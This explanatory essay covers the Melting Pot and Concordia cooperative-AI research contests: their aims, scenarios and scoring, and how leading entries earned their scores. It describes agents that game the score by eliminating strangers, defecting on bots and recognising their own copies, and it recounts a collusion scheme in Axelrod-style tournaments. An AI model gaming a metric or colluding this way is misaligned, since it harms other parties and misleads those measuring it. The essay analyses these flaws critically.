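# Research contests as field-building for cooperative AI: Melting Pot and Concordia

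## Cooperative AI and what its research contests were meant to do

Cooperative AI is a branch of AI research that aims to build systems that help machines and people achieve joint gains. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, ran two public contests in the field with Google DeepMind and several universities. Both were part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. The 2023 contest, Melting Pot, was for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more numerical reward. The 2024 contest, Concordia, was for agents built around a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. The organisers wanted to measure how well such agents cooperate. They also hoped to bring more researchers into the subject, as part of what funders call field-building, or work meant to increase the people, tools and money devoted to a research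 area.

### A small social dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the problem. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
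| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player half a point more, whatever the other player does. It earns 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.5 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had cooperated.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after every round the players have a probability *p* of meeting again, and that a single defection ends cooperation for good. Steady cooperation is then worth 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*), while defecting at once is worth 1.5. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection whenever *p* is at least one third. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does would solve the dilemma even in a single round. Much of the research in cooperative AI is about such remedies.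 For example, Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents a framework for comparing mechanisms that sustain cooperation among language-model agents in social dilemmas.

In a mixed-motive setting, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Chess is not mixed-motive, because one side's gain is always the other's loss, and neither is a game in which all players share one goal. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) lists everyday examples: a shared resource that overuse would deplete, a public good that everyone hopes others will pay for, and a negotiation in which both sides want a deal but prefer different terms. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish such problems from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine's goals match its user's intentions. They describe alignment as a "vertical" relation between a person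 and the machine that serves them. In their account, cooperative AI takes each party's preferences as given and deals with the "horizontal" relations among several parties, none of whom has authority over the others. It overlaps with multi-agent safety, research on harms that arise from interactions among AI systems rather than from a single system.

The contest organisers wanted to measure what they called cooperative intelligence. Trivedi and colleagues define it informally as an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. They adapted this from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The addition of social welfare matters because a player who defects against a cooperator in the table above does well by Legg and Hutter's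 standard, with 1.5 points, but lowers the pair's total from 2 points to 1.

### The case that the area was short of people

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* set out the field's programme. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote it with colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Waterloo for a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020. They grouped the abilities that cooperation requires into four kinds: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and rules. In a shorter commentary in *Nature* in May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

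Funding soon followed the 2020 paper, which the Centre for the Governance of AI's page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* credits with the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. The funder was a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation chooses what to support by importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how little labour and money an area receives relative to its importance. To explain neglectedness, it asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" The foundation listed prizes and tournaments among its possible activities from early on.

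The founders' evidence that cooperation was neglected came from a citation count by Dafoe and colleagues. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by whether the parties' interests agreed, conflicted or did some of each. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics and 4% for other multi-agent research. Dafoe and colleagues called their sorting a rough proxy, and the figures measure attention to games like chess, not the number of people who work on cooperation. The figures are consistent with the history of multi-agent learning, whose best-known successes had come in backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. Two-player games of pure conflict are also mathematically convenient because their solutions are comparatively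 easy to compute and carry worst-case guarantees.

The claim is harder to defend outside machine learning. Biologists, economists and political scientists have studied cooperation for decades, and Dafoe and colleagues cite a 1997 article in which Sarit Kraus urged computer scientists to work on mixed motives. They also noted that reinforcement learning researchers were already turning to games of shared interest, such as the card game Hanabi. Their proposal therefore assumed that researchers in different disciplines would achieve more with a common problem and vocabulary. They saw a need to act soon because cooperation depends on conventions and precedents, and early AI systems could entrench poor ones.

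The people who called the area neglected also had a stake in its growth, since four of the six who wrote the *Nature* commentary are trustees of the foundation. But Iyad Rahwan, a researcher who studied how algorithms could learn to work with people, also told MIT Technology Review, in *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, that interactions without a strict winner and loser had been "a blind spot for ambitious AI projects". The foundation still sees a shortage, and wrote in its *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* that the field needs more people who combine a strong computer science background with a grounding in game theory.

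### The organisers' aims

| Contest | Year | Type of agent | Hosts | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | 2023 | Reinforcement-learning agents | Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, MIT | $10,000 |
| Concordia | 2024 | Language-model agents | Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley, UCL | $10,000 |

*Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement for entrants, lists three aims: to drive progress in cooperative AI and multi-agent learning, to build consensus on metrics for cooperation, and to engage the wider research community. The foundation's description of its $134,175 grant to MIT for the contest mentions only the development of a benchmark, a standard test on which researchers can compare systems.

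Trivedi and colleagues describe the objective as "differential" progress, meaning advancing abilities that serve safety or welfare faster than abilities that can equally do harm. This distinction is hard to apply in cooperative AI because many cooperative skills have hostile uses. An agent that can commit to a peace agreement can also commit to carrying out a threat, and one that models its partner's beliefs well is better able to deceive that partner. Even if every score went up, a contest would miss this objective if it made agents more capable in general but no more inclined to raise anyone else's welfare.

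Concordia's organisers first repeated the Melting Pot aims almost word for word, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, and ranked them after the contest. The foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a March 2025 post by the lead organiser, Chandler Smith, states that the primary goal was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. Good agents, and a technical report on which designs cooperate best, came second. A ranking published after the event is weaker evidence of intent than one announced beforehand, but the preparations suggest that community mattered from the start. Before the contest opened, the foundation and Apart Research, a group that runs research hackathons, held a weekend event for prospective entrants. The teams also had a shared chat group.

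### How a contest might enlarge a field

The argument for contests as field-building has several steps, each of which can fail independently. The first is a shared task. Without one, a newcomer who wants to study mixed motives must build a simulated world, write the rules and train partners for the agent to meet. Earlier contests had covered single skills such as negotiation, but Trivedi and colleagues saw no general benchmark for comparing how learning agents cooperate across different mixed-motive settings and partners. The Melting Pot organisers supplied the worlds, the partners and working starter code so that a team could submit an entry early and improve it.

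To attract entrants, the foundation offered up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants for each contest, on top of the prizes. This support was for researchers from underrepresented or poorly resourced groups. Concordia entrants received $33,000 in computing support. The foundation also invited the top performers to co-author a paper on the results, which may matter more to a doctoral student than a share of $10,000. NeurIPS gave the contests prestige and an audience, and encouraged organisers to seek broad participation and write up their findings.

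Entrants are supposed to learn the subject by working on it. The Melting Pot contest was scheduled to run for more than 130 days, long enough for a team to watch its agents fail and investigate why. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the Concordia specification as a way to tell participants what kind of solution the designers wanted. The final tests used situations and partners that entrants had not seen, so the best agent would have to work out what counted as cooperation in each new setting, and a team trying to build such an agent would have to think about that too.

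When many teams work on the same test, their results are also comparable, and without an agreed measure researchers have trouble telling whether their field is advancing. Dafoe and colleagues had asked for tasks in which cooperation is crucial to success, learnable and measurable. Finally, some entrants have to stay in the field. The field-building case depends most on this step, but the organisers planned least for it. Apart from the joint paper, neither announcement offers entrants anything after the conference. But in a small field, even a few people who stayed would matter.

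Research contests like these have an encouraging precedent. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played them against one another in two tournaments. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both. Forty years later, Dafoe and colleagues still use it to explain what makes cooperation stable.

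### The worry about benchmark engineering

A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect the contest to fail once entrants start work. Prizes go to the highest score, so entrants with a deadline will look for the easiest way to raise their score, which may have little to do with cooperation. Raising a score without adding the ability it is meant to measure is called benchmark engineering. On this view, entrants learn the quirks of one piece of software, collect their prizes and move on to the next contest, whatever its subject. The organisers are left with only a leaderboard, and if other researchers adopt the test, a mistaken measure becomes widely accepted in the field.

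How serious this worry is depends on how closely the score tracks cooperation. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted Melting Pot, told entrants that "success requires demonstrating true cooperative intelligence". Smith and colleagues likewise wanted settings in which an agent does well if, and only if, it seizes opportunities for mutual gain. The "only if" is hard to guarantee. Suppose an agent playing for the payoffs above is scored by its own average reward over many rounds, and half its partners always cooperate while the other half always defect. An agent that always defects scores highest, averaging 0.75 a round, compared with about 0.5 for tit for tat and 0.25 for an agent that always cooperates. If all the partners play tit for tat instead, the constant defector falls to nearly zero and a cooperator earns 1. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, so whether it rewards cooperation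 depends only on which partners the organisers choose.

Success in Axelrod's tournaments also depended on the mix of opponents. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) reports a study of more than 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments. Strategies that had excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against a wider variety of opponents.

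Ranking contestants also distorts their incentives, as Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, an essay on the foundation's website. If only the top places are rewarded, a strategy with a one-in-ten chance of winning and a nine-in-ten chance of coming last can be more attractive than one that reliably finishes around fifteenth. Competitors who play each other also have a reason for spite, since harming a rival may push that rival down the table. Oesterheld expects this effect to be small in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where players have few ways to harm a rival without losing much themselves, and larger in complex games or with few contestants. Melting Pot entrants had no such motive, because their agents met only the organisers' agents. Concordia entrants could have had it, because the top five entries played one another to settle the overall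 winner.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) warned that without tests on unfamiliar partners, researchers risk "fooling ourselves" about progress, since agents may merely have adapted to one another. Both contests therefore kept some scenarios back for the final scoring. This is a good defence against memorising particular opponents but a weaker one against a flaw in the score itself, because an agent that profits at its partners' expense can do so with strangers as well. Trivedi and colleagues later conceded that several leading entries had optimised heavily for the single metric.

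Entries that exploit a loophole still have some use. In their abstract for the conference session, Trivedi and colleagues said they wanted to see what sort of solutions the current definitions of cooperative intelligence would lead to, and a team that finds a loophole has shown where the score fails to match the definition. That discovery helps the designers of the next test most. It adds a researcher to the field only if someone on the team becomes curious about the loophole and keeps working on it.

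## How the Melting Pot contest tested and scored cooperation

The contest used Melting Pot, a suite of simulated games that DeepMind had released in 2021. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented the suite as a way to measure how well agents do among players they have never met. In the paper's experiments, some agents that had shared rewards during training learned to cooperate with one another, but defectors could exploit them in the tests.

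Such tests used to be laborious because building a new test environment takes about as much work as building a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues avoided most of that work by keeping the game and changing the other players, whose behaviour is part of any agent's environment. Their first release had more than 80 test situations. *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the suite to more than 250, based on over 50 games.

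### Familiar worlds and unfamiliar players

A substrate is a world and its rules without the other players, including the map, the objects and the effects of each action. Entrants could train on the contest's substrates as much as they liked. The agents they submitted were the focal agents, and the organisers' own bots made up the background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and sets the number of agents of each kind. In the final test, the focal agents met bots they had not trained with.

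A scenario with *m* focal agents and *n* bots is in resident mode if *m* > *n* and in visitor mode if *m* < *n*. (Trivedi and colleagues misprint the second inequality in one passage of the contest report, but the appendix has it right.) Residents have to keep cooperating when a few strangers arrive, while visitors have to recognise and adapt to local customs. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in both cases. Focal agents are in the minority in 12 of the 22 scenarios the organisers made public.

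For each game, the contest software drew the focal agents from the group a team had submitted, which could be a single agent copied as often as necessary. This made a fixed division of labour risky, because the draw might leave out an agent that the others had been trained to rely on for a chore. Agents could signal to each other only through visible actions. Each saw an image of the 11 × 11 squares around it, with nine rows ahead and one behind.

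AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) let entrants build and train agents however they preferred, so a team could write an agent's behaviour by hand. Melting Pot's developers had argued that researchers could have this freedom in training because a rigorous test would judge all agents by the same standard.

### Four social dilemmas

The organisers chose four substrates that they thought were varied, solvable and required cooperation. *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena* sets the classic game in a world where eight players walk around and collect objects. Green objects stand for cooperation and red ones for defection. When one player hits another with an "interaction beam", both receive a payoff that depends on what they have collected. Two full cooperators get 3 each and two full defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the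 cooperator gets 0.

A mixed collection counts as a mixed strategy. Players start with one object of each colour. A player who then picks up two green ones has three green and one red, and plays as if cooperating with probability ¾. Two such players earn about 2.7 each. Players can also choose whom to approach.

In *Clean Up*, seven players earn a point for every apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard near a river that steadily fills with pollution. They grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier and stop growing beyond a certain level of pollution. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, and earns nothing while cleaning. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, but each player would earn more in the short run by eating while somebody else cleans. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 time steps, which they could use to punish those who never clean.

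*Allelopathic Harvest* has sixteen players and 348 berry plants, and the plants start out equally divided among red, green and blue. The chance that a berry ripens in a given step is proportional to the number of plants of its colour, so a field of one colour produces berries about three times as fast as an even mixture. However, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green, and a berry is worth 2 points to players who prefer its colour and 1 to everyone else.

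Suppose each player eats an equal share of the berries that ripen. A player who prefers green averages 4/3 points per berry in the mixed field and only 1 in an all-red field, but the all-red field produces three times as many berries, so it is worth more than twice as much to that player. An all-green field would be worth twice as much as the all-red one. Both groups therefore want a single colour but disagree about which. Replanting also takes time that a player could spend eating, so each player is tempted to leave it to others.

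In *Territory: Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms and claim walls by painting them. Once the paint has dried, a wall earns its owner a small random income for as long as the claim lasts. If all the players keep to their own rooms, each has a steady income. A player can also break through a wall and take over a neighbour's room. Two hits from a beam destroy a wall permanently or remove a player for the rest of the game, and all of a removed player's walls become free to claim. An invader may gain a lot, but it leaves its own room undefended and can set off a wider conflict in which everyone loses walls.

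### How the organisers built the bots

The bots were reinforcement learning agents too. Their designers chose a behaviour and then looked for a reward that would produce it. They could use information that focal agents do not see to reward a bot for particular events in the game, such as cleaning the river or hitting another player.

A single reward is often not enough to train behaviour that depends on what others do, so the designers used a method they called the "puppet". They trained a neural network to pursue several simple goals, changed the goal at random intervals, and rewarded the network for following the current one. A short program then chose goals during the game using rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". For example, they made a bot for *Clean Up* that cleans only if other players are cleaning.

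The bots also had to work with agents that entrants had not yet built. The designers therefore trained some bots alongside others that pursued the game's ordinary reward, since entrants' agents were likely to do the same. They then watched each candidate bot play 10 to 30 games with other bots and rejected those that did not behave as intended. This check could not show how a bot would respond to a strategy that none of the other bots used.

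*Melting Pot 2.0* describes the public scenarios in detail, including these five:

| Substrate | Focal agents + bots | What the bots do | What pays for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 6 + 1 | Clean only while at least two others are cleaning | Having at least two agents clean some of the time |
| Clean Up | 4 + 3 | Eat apples and never clean | Doing all the cleaning, preferably together |
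| Clean Up | 3 + 4 | Clean a great deal, whatever the visitors do | Only eating |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 + 7 | Cooperate until a player defects on them, then defect for the rest of the game | Cooperating |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 + 7 | Always cooperate | Defecting |

No simple rule works in all of these scenarios. Always cleaning wastes time among the altruists, where even the whole group does best if the visitors only eat. But an agent that never cleans loses the reciprocator's help and goes hungry among the free riders.

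The unconditional cooperators are harder to justify in a test of cooperation, because a focal agent earns the most by defecting on them, which lowers the pair's total. *Melting Pot 2.0* defends including them on the grounds that a focal agent does not know in advance what kind of bot it is facing, and a trial defection would lose the agent a lot of reward if the bot never forgives. But entrants had the code for the public bots and could study how each type behaved.

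### From public scenarios to the final test

| Phase | Scenarios | Games per scenario | Information for entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | Scores, and the bots' code and properties |
| Practice generalisation | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | Scores only |
| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out | 80 | Final result |

For the practice phase, the organisers drew three held-out scenarios at random from each substrate. Over ten days, teams could submit agents twice a day, see their scores and make changes. They then chose up to three of these submissions for the final evaluation, where only the best counted.

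This made the final test less of a surprise than the term "held-out" suggests. Teams could check their scores on nearly a quarter of its scenarios up to twenty times, although they never had access to the bots. The other 39 scenarios were new to them but came from the same distribution, with variations in features such as the number of agents on each side and the mix of bot types. Trivedi and colleagues later suspected that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had expected. A high final score is therefore good evidence that agents could handle variations on familiar kinds of bots, but weaker evidence that they could handle new kinds.

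Submissions played 80 games in each of 51 scenarios, or 4,080 in all, which made luck a minor factor. But eight weaker submissions played only 20 games per scenario, according to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a re-analysis that some of the organisers co-wrote.

The re-analysis also raises doubts about which abilities the final test measured. The organisers had labelled each held-out scenario with the abilities it was supposed to require, from a list of 16 that included forgiveness, reciprocity and teaching. Tešić and colleagues found that two groups of labels applied to identical sets of scenarios: partner choice, time pressure and ostracism in one group, and teaching and sanctioning in the other. The results could not separate the abilities within each group, which left 13 distinct labels. Agents should tend to score lower on scenarios that require an ability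 than on those that do not, but this held for only seven of the 13. This pattern is uncertain because some abilities appeared in only a handful of scenarios.

### From rewards to a score

Let *N* be the number of players in a scenario, *m* of them focal. Let *Rᵢ* be the total reward that player *i* can expect over a game, and let *cᵢ* be 1 if the player is a focal agent and 0 if it is a bot. The per-capita focal return is the average for the focal agents alone:

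R̄ = (1/*m*) × (*c*₁*R*₁ + *c*₂*R*₂ + … + *c_N* *R_N*)

Social welfare is the total for everyone, bots included:

*w* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R_N*

Trivedi and colleagues chose this plain sum for simplicity and took no position on whether it is the best measure of welfare. One alternative they mention is Rawlsian welfare, which depends on how well the worst-off player does.

Their formula for cooperative intelligence averages the focal return over scenarios:

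CI(*F*) = ∫ R̄(*F*(*M*) | *S*) d*P*(*S*)

Here *F* is a training method, *F*(*M*) is the group of agents it produces for substrate *M*, *S* is a scenario, and *P* determines how much weight each scenario gets. The organisers' informal definition requires agents to promote social welfare, but the formula does not include it. The organisers accounted for it only by choosing scenarios where an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. An agent may not have to promote social welfare to achieve those goals, and the formula gives no extra credit for doing so.

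Rewards in the four games are on different scales, so the organisers converted them with the results of the baseline agents in *Melting Pot 2.0*. In each scenario, the worst baseline's return counts as 0 and the best one's as 1:

scenario score = (R̄ − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

An agent scores above 1 if it beats every baseline and below 0 if it does worse than all of them. The final score was the average over the scenarios in each substrate and then over the four substrates (AIcrowd, 2023). Each substrate therefore counted equally, so on the public set, each of the three scenarios in *Allelopathic Harvest* carried three times the weight of each of the nine in *Clean Up*.

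A score of 1.0 means that an agent matched the best published baseline, not that it reached a fixed level of cooperation. The baselines included standard learning algorithms, an agent that acted at random, and "exploiters", which had trained directly on the test scenario to maximise their own reward. Across the suite, the random agent's result was often set as 0 and an exploiter's as 1, so the standard to beat was frequently a selfish agent trained on the test itself. In other scenarios the exploiter was not a useful standard. Among the free riders in *Clean Up*, for example, it did no better than the random agent. A score above 1.0 therefore shows that an agent improved on earlier ones, but not how much better it could have done.

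### When removing a stranger raises the score

One public scenario in *Territory: Rooms* has eight focal agents and a bot that does nothing. The focal agents can easily eliminate the bot and divide nine rooms among eight players. The scenario is meant to test whether the extra room causes them to fight among themselves. Eliminating the bot does not reduce its income because it never claims a wall, whereas a bot that had claimed the walls of its own room would lose its income.

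In an example with invented numbers, two focal agents share a world with one background agent. If they leave it alone, they earn 10 points each and the background agent earns 6. If they remove it at the start and take over its walls, they earn 12 each and the background agent earns nothing.

| | Each focal agent | Background agent | Per-capita focal return | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
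| Stranger stays | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| Stranger removed | 12 | 0 | 12 | 24 |

The focal agents gain 4 points between them and the stranger loses 6, so the three players together are 2 points worse off. Yet the contest score rises. If the worst and best baselines in this scenario had earned 2 and 10 points (also invented), the normalised score would go from 1.0 to 1.25. By the organisers' formula, agents that eliminated the stranger would have more cooperative intelligence than agents that lived alongside it. Some leading entries used such tactics.

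The score and social welfare conflict less when bots can respond. If focal agents stop cleaning in *Clean Up*, the reciprocators stop too, and they all have fewer apples. The unforgiving bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma punish a defector for the rest of the game. But an eliminated player cannot retaliate or withdraw its help, and of the four substrates, only *Territory: Rooms* makes elimination permanent.

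Melting Pot's developers left the bots' rewards out of the main score because they wanted one measure for the whole suite, and total return is useless in games of pure conflict, where it is always zero. This reason hardly applied to the contest, since none of its four substrates is a game of pure conflict. A better objection to total return is that it rewards agents for letting others exploit them. In the contest's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector raises the pair's total from 2 to 5 but earns nothing. The organisers wanted agents that cooperate without being too easy to exploit, and neither the main score nor total return measures that on its own.

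In 2021, two years before the contest, Leibo and colleagues had already proposed supplementing focal return with secondary measures of the bots' average return and how equally the bots shared it. In their tests, bots earned more on average alongside agents trained on shared rewards than alongside selfish agents, but the agents trained on shared rewards had lower focal returns overall. But to have enough bots in each game, Leibo and colleagues left out the resident-mode scenarios, in which several focal agents can gang up on a lone stranger.

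## How the leading Melting Pot entries earned their scores

Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best published baseline. The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules by hand for each of the four games, and its agents did no learning. Trivedi and colleagues had invited "multi-agent reinforcement learning solutions" in their abstract for the conference session, but the official rules allowed any method.

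The confidence intervals of the leading teams barely overlapped, so luck does not explain the ranking. Trivedi and colleagues also got the same order, with smaller gaps, when they ignored the best and worst quarter of the games. Whether the high scores reflect cooperation depends on how the agents earned them.

### The winning rules

In *Clean Up*, where players have to leave an orchard to clean a river, the winning agents first walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two agents nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line become full-time harvesters. An agent that has not reached the wall by then becomes an extra cleaner. The agents cannot send messages, so they use the line-up to assign roles.

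A cleaner leaves to eat apples if, in the last 20 steps, it has seen no dirt or has seen enough other players in the water. The first cleaner must see two others and the second three, which makes it less likely that both leave at once. A cleaner returns to the river after three steps on the grass without seeing an apple.

These few rules work with very different strangers. Among free riders, the two cleaners see only each other in the water and keep cleaning. Among altruists, they see plenty of other cleaners and leave to eat apples, which is the best visitors can do there. If one reciprocating bot joins them, the first cleaner sees two others in the water and leaves the cleaning to them until the apples run out.

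The rules for *Territory: Rooms* are much more hostile. An agent begins each game with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of its claiming beam, which paints walls from a distance. Its copies do the same, so it treats any neighbour that does not follow the sequence as a stranger. It can usually see only four of the eight other players at this point, so when two players first see each other, each must fire the claiming beam to identify itself. Because an agent has only eight others to greet, it also treats any player it sees fire the claiming beam more than eight times as a stranger.

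After the opening sequence, the agent walks to the nearest wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a stranger, claims it, and looks for the next one. From step 70, it breaks through walls to reach others. It plans its route with breadth-first search, a method that checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it finds the shortest path. It treats squares where a stranger could hit it as obstacles.

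If the agent can reach a stranger, it manoeuvres to get the stranger within range. Players must wait briefly between shots, and the agent tracks when strangers last fired so it can attack during the delay. When it is injured or has just fired, it retreats to the reachable spot farthest from every stranger in view. A successful hunt frees all of the stranger's walls.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the winning agents prefer to defect. They look for red objects, which stand for defection, and pick up green ones only if they see no red. Once an agent has collected two of either colour, it interacts with the nearest available player. The team wrote no rule for recognising copies in this game, so its agents defect on one another too. Two agents with two red objects each would earn about 1.7 each, compared with about 2.7 if both had collected green.

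The rules for *Allelopathic Harvest* are the simplest. An agent eats the nearest ripe berry, turns other plants red if nothing is ripe, and shoots any green player that comes within range. The team also submitted a version that preferred green.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of this approach to steady refinement. The team could watch its agents play, find a mistake and correct the rule that caused it, which was practical because the four games are easy for a person to understand. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage in games with more complicated rules.

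### How other leading teams built their agents

| Team | Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | *Territory: Rooms* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Prefers to defect | Signals to copies and hunts strangers |
| rookie | Value decomposition plus preset rules | Each agent is a fixed cooperator or defector | Signals to copies and takes strangers' territory |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Cooperates until others defect repeatedly | Guards its own room, then invades late in the game |
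| Tess-v1 | Reward shaping | Trained to cooperate | Trained to claim walls and eliminate players |
| MeltingTeam | Actor-critic learning | Trained to cooperate | Trained to claim walls and hit players |

The rules that monkey_king wrote by hand are less aggressive. In *Territory: Rooms*, its agents spend the first 35 steps painting their own rooms and then stand guard in the middle. If someone repaints one of their walls, they repaint it and take the intruder's wall as well. They start claiming unoccupied neighbouring walls at step 100. From step 200, they invade the room above, but only if most of its walls are unclaimed.

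The runner-up, rookie, combined rules with learning. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, describe how the team labelled the objects in 1,000 images from the games and trained a network to recognise them. The agents then learned with a value decomposition network, a method for deciding which agent deserves credit when a group earns a reward together. Each agent *i* estimates the value *Qᵢ* of its possible actions from what it has seen, and the value for the group is the sum of these estimates:

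*Q*(total) = *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + … + *Qₙ*

Training adjusts all the estimates together until their sum predicts the group's combined future reward. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest *Qᵢ*, without consulting the others, and the choices together maximise the sum. An agent trained this way can learn to clean a river even if its teammates eat all the apples. The team's agents did especially well in *Clean Up*, where they used almost no preset rules.

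In the other games, rookie relied on rules for telling copies of its own agents from strangers. Its agents opened *Territory: Rooms* by painting only the middle wall on each side as a signal, then moved into other players' territory. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, they were supposed to identify themselves by turning blue, an unpopular colour, once all the berries were the same colour. But the team had swapped the codes for red and blue and discovered the error only on the last day, so rookie did badly in that game.

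Tess-v1 used reward shaping, which adds rewards for useful intermediate actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents received 1 point for collecting a cooperative object and 30 for a cooperative interaction, and lost 1 for collecting a defection object. In *Clean Up*, the team recorded which agents had cleaned during the last ten steps and rewarded them whenever anyone ate an apple. This taught them to clean where it would help the apples grow, since firing the cleaning beam at random brought no reward.

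Shaped rewards can also have side effects. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, the Tess-v1 team first gave its agents one point each for eating a berry, planting red or eliminating a player who had planted another colour. The agents shot too often, so the team raised the reward for eating to 1.25 and halved the reward for eliminating players. Training the agents only against one another also failed, because they all ended up planting red, which left nobody to shoot, and they unlearned shooting.

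MeltingTeam used actor-critic methods, in which one part of the system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns to favour actions that earn more reward than the critic estimated. In *Clean Up*, each agent received the group's average reward during training, plus a bonus for cleaning that was smaller than the reward for an apple. For *Territory: Rooms*, the team trained a single agent among idle players until it learned to break through walls and claim territory, then added a second learning agent, and finally a third or fourth. The team also tried training against the organisers' public bots, but stopped because this slowed training and helped little.

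### Why it paid to recognise one's own copies

Several teams tried to tell their own agents from strangers because the scoring rule rewarded treating them differently. In the contest's Prisoner's Dilemma, two focal agents that cooperate with each other average 3 points. If one defects on the other, they average 2.5, and if both defect, they average 1. But when a focal agent meets a bot, only the focal agent's payoff counts, and defecting earns it 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So unless the bots retaliate, an entry scores highest by cooperating with its own copies and defecting on everyone else.

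MeltingTeam thought this was the ideal strategy, but its agents could not tell copies from bots by their appearance. The team instead trained them to cooperate with everyone, which scored better than always defecting, and called the discriminating strategy an interesting direction for future work. Favoring that strategy was a reasonable response to the scoring, though odd in a contest about cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

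Copies mattered much less in Robert Axelrod's original tournaments. Each entrant could submit only one program, which played one copy of itself and otherwise played different programs. For the twentieth anniversary in 2004, the organisers of a new tournament invited researchers to submit several programs each. They also introduced random errors that occasionally turned a cooperative move into a defection.

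A team from the University of Southampton won. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) report in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* that they entered four groups of 28 programs, 112 in all. Slany and Kienreich, two rival entrants, report a total of 223 programs in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, so Southampton supplied just over half the field.

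Each Southampton program opened a match with a fixed series of moves that worked as a password. If two ordinary members recognised each other, they cooperated for the rest of the match. If a member recognised its group's leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member nothing. Members defected continually against all other programs, which held down the scores of the leader's rivals. The passwords used error-correcting codes, so a program could recognise one even if a random error had changed one of its moves.

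In the league without random errors, Southampton programs took the top three places. The winner scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the 100,611 scored by the best program from outside the team. Rogers and colleagues, who concentrate on tournaments with errors, report a winning margin of 13%. In its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), the university attributed the victory to agents that could "collude".

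A group could have an effect even when it made up less than half the field. Rogers and colleagues also simulated tournaments against 18 standard programs, with one move in ten going wrong. A leader with one supporter won 48% of them, and when the leader had four supporters, a program from the group won 96%. The leader played ordinary tit for tat against outsiders, but with four supporters it averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.10 for an independent program playing tit for tat.

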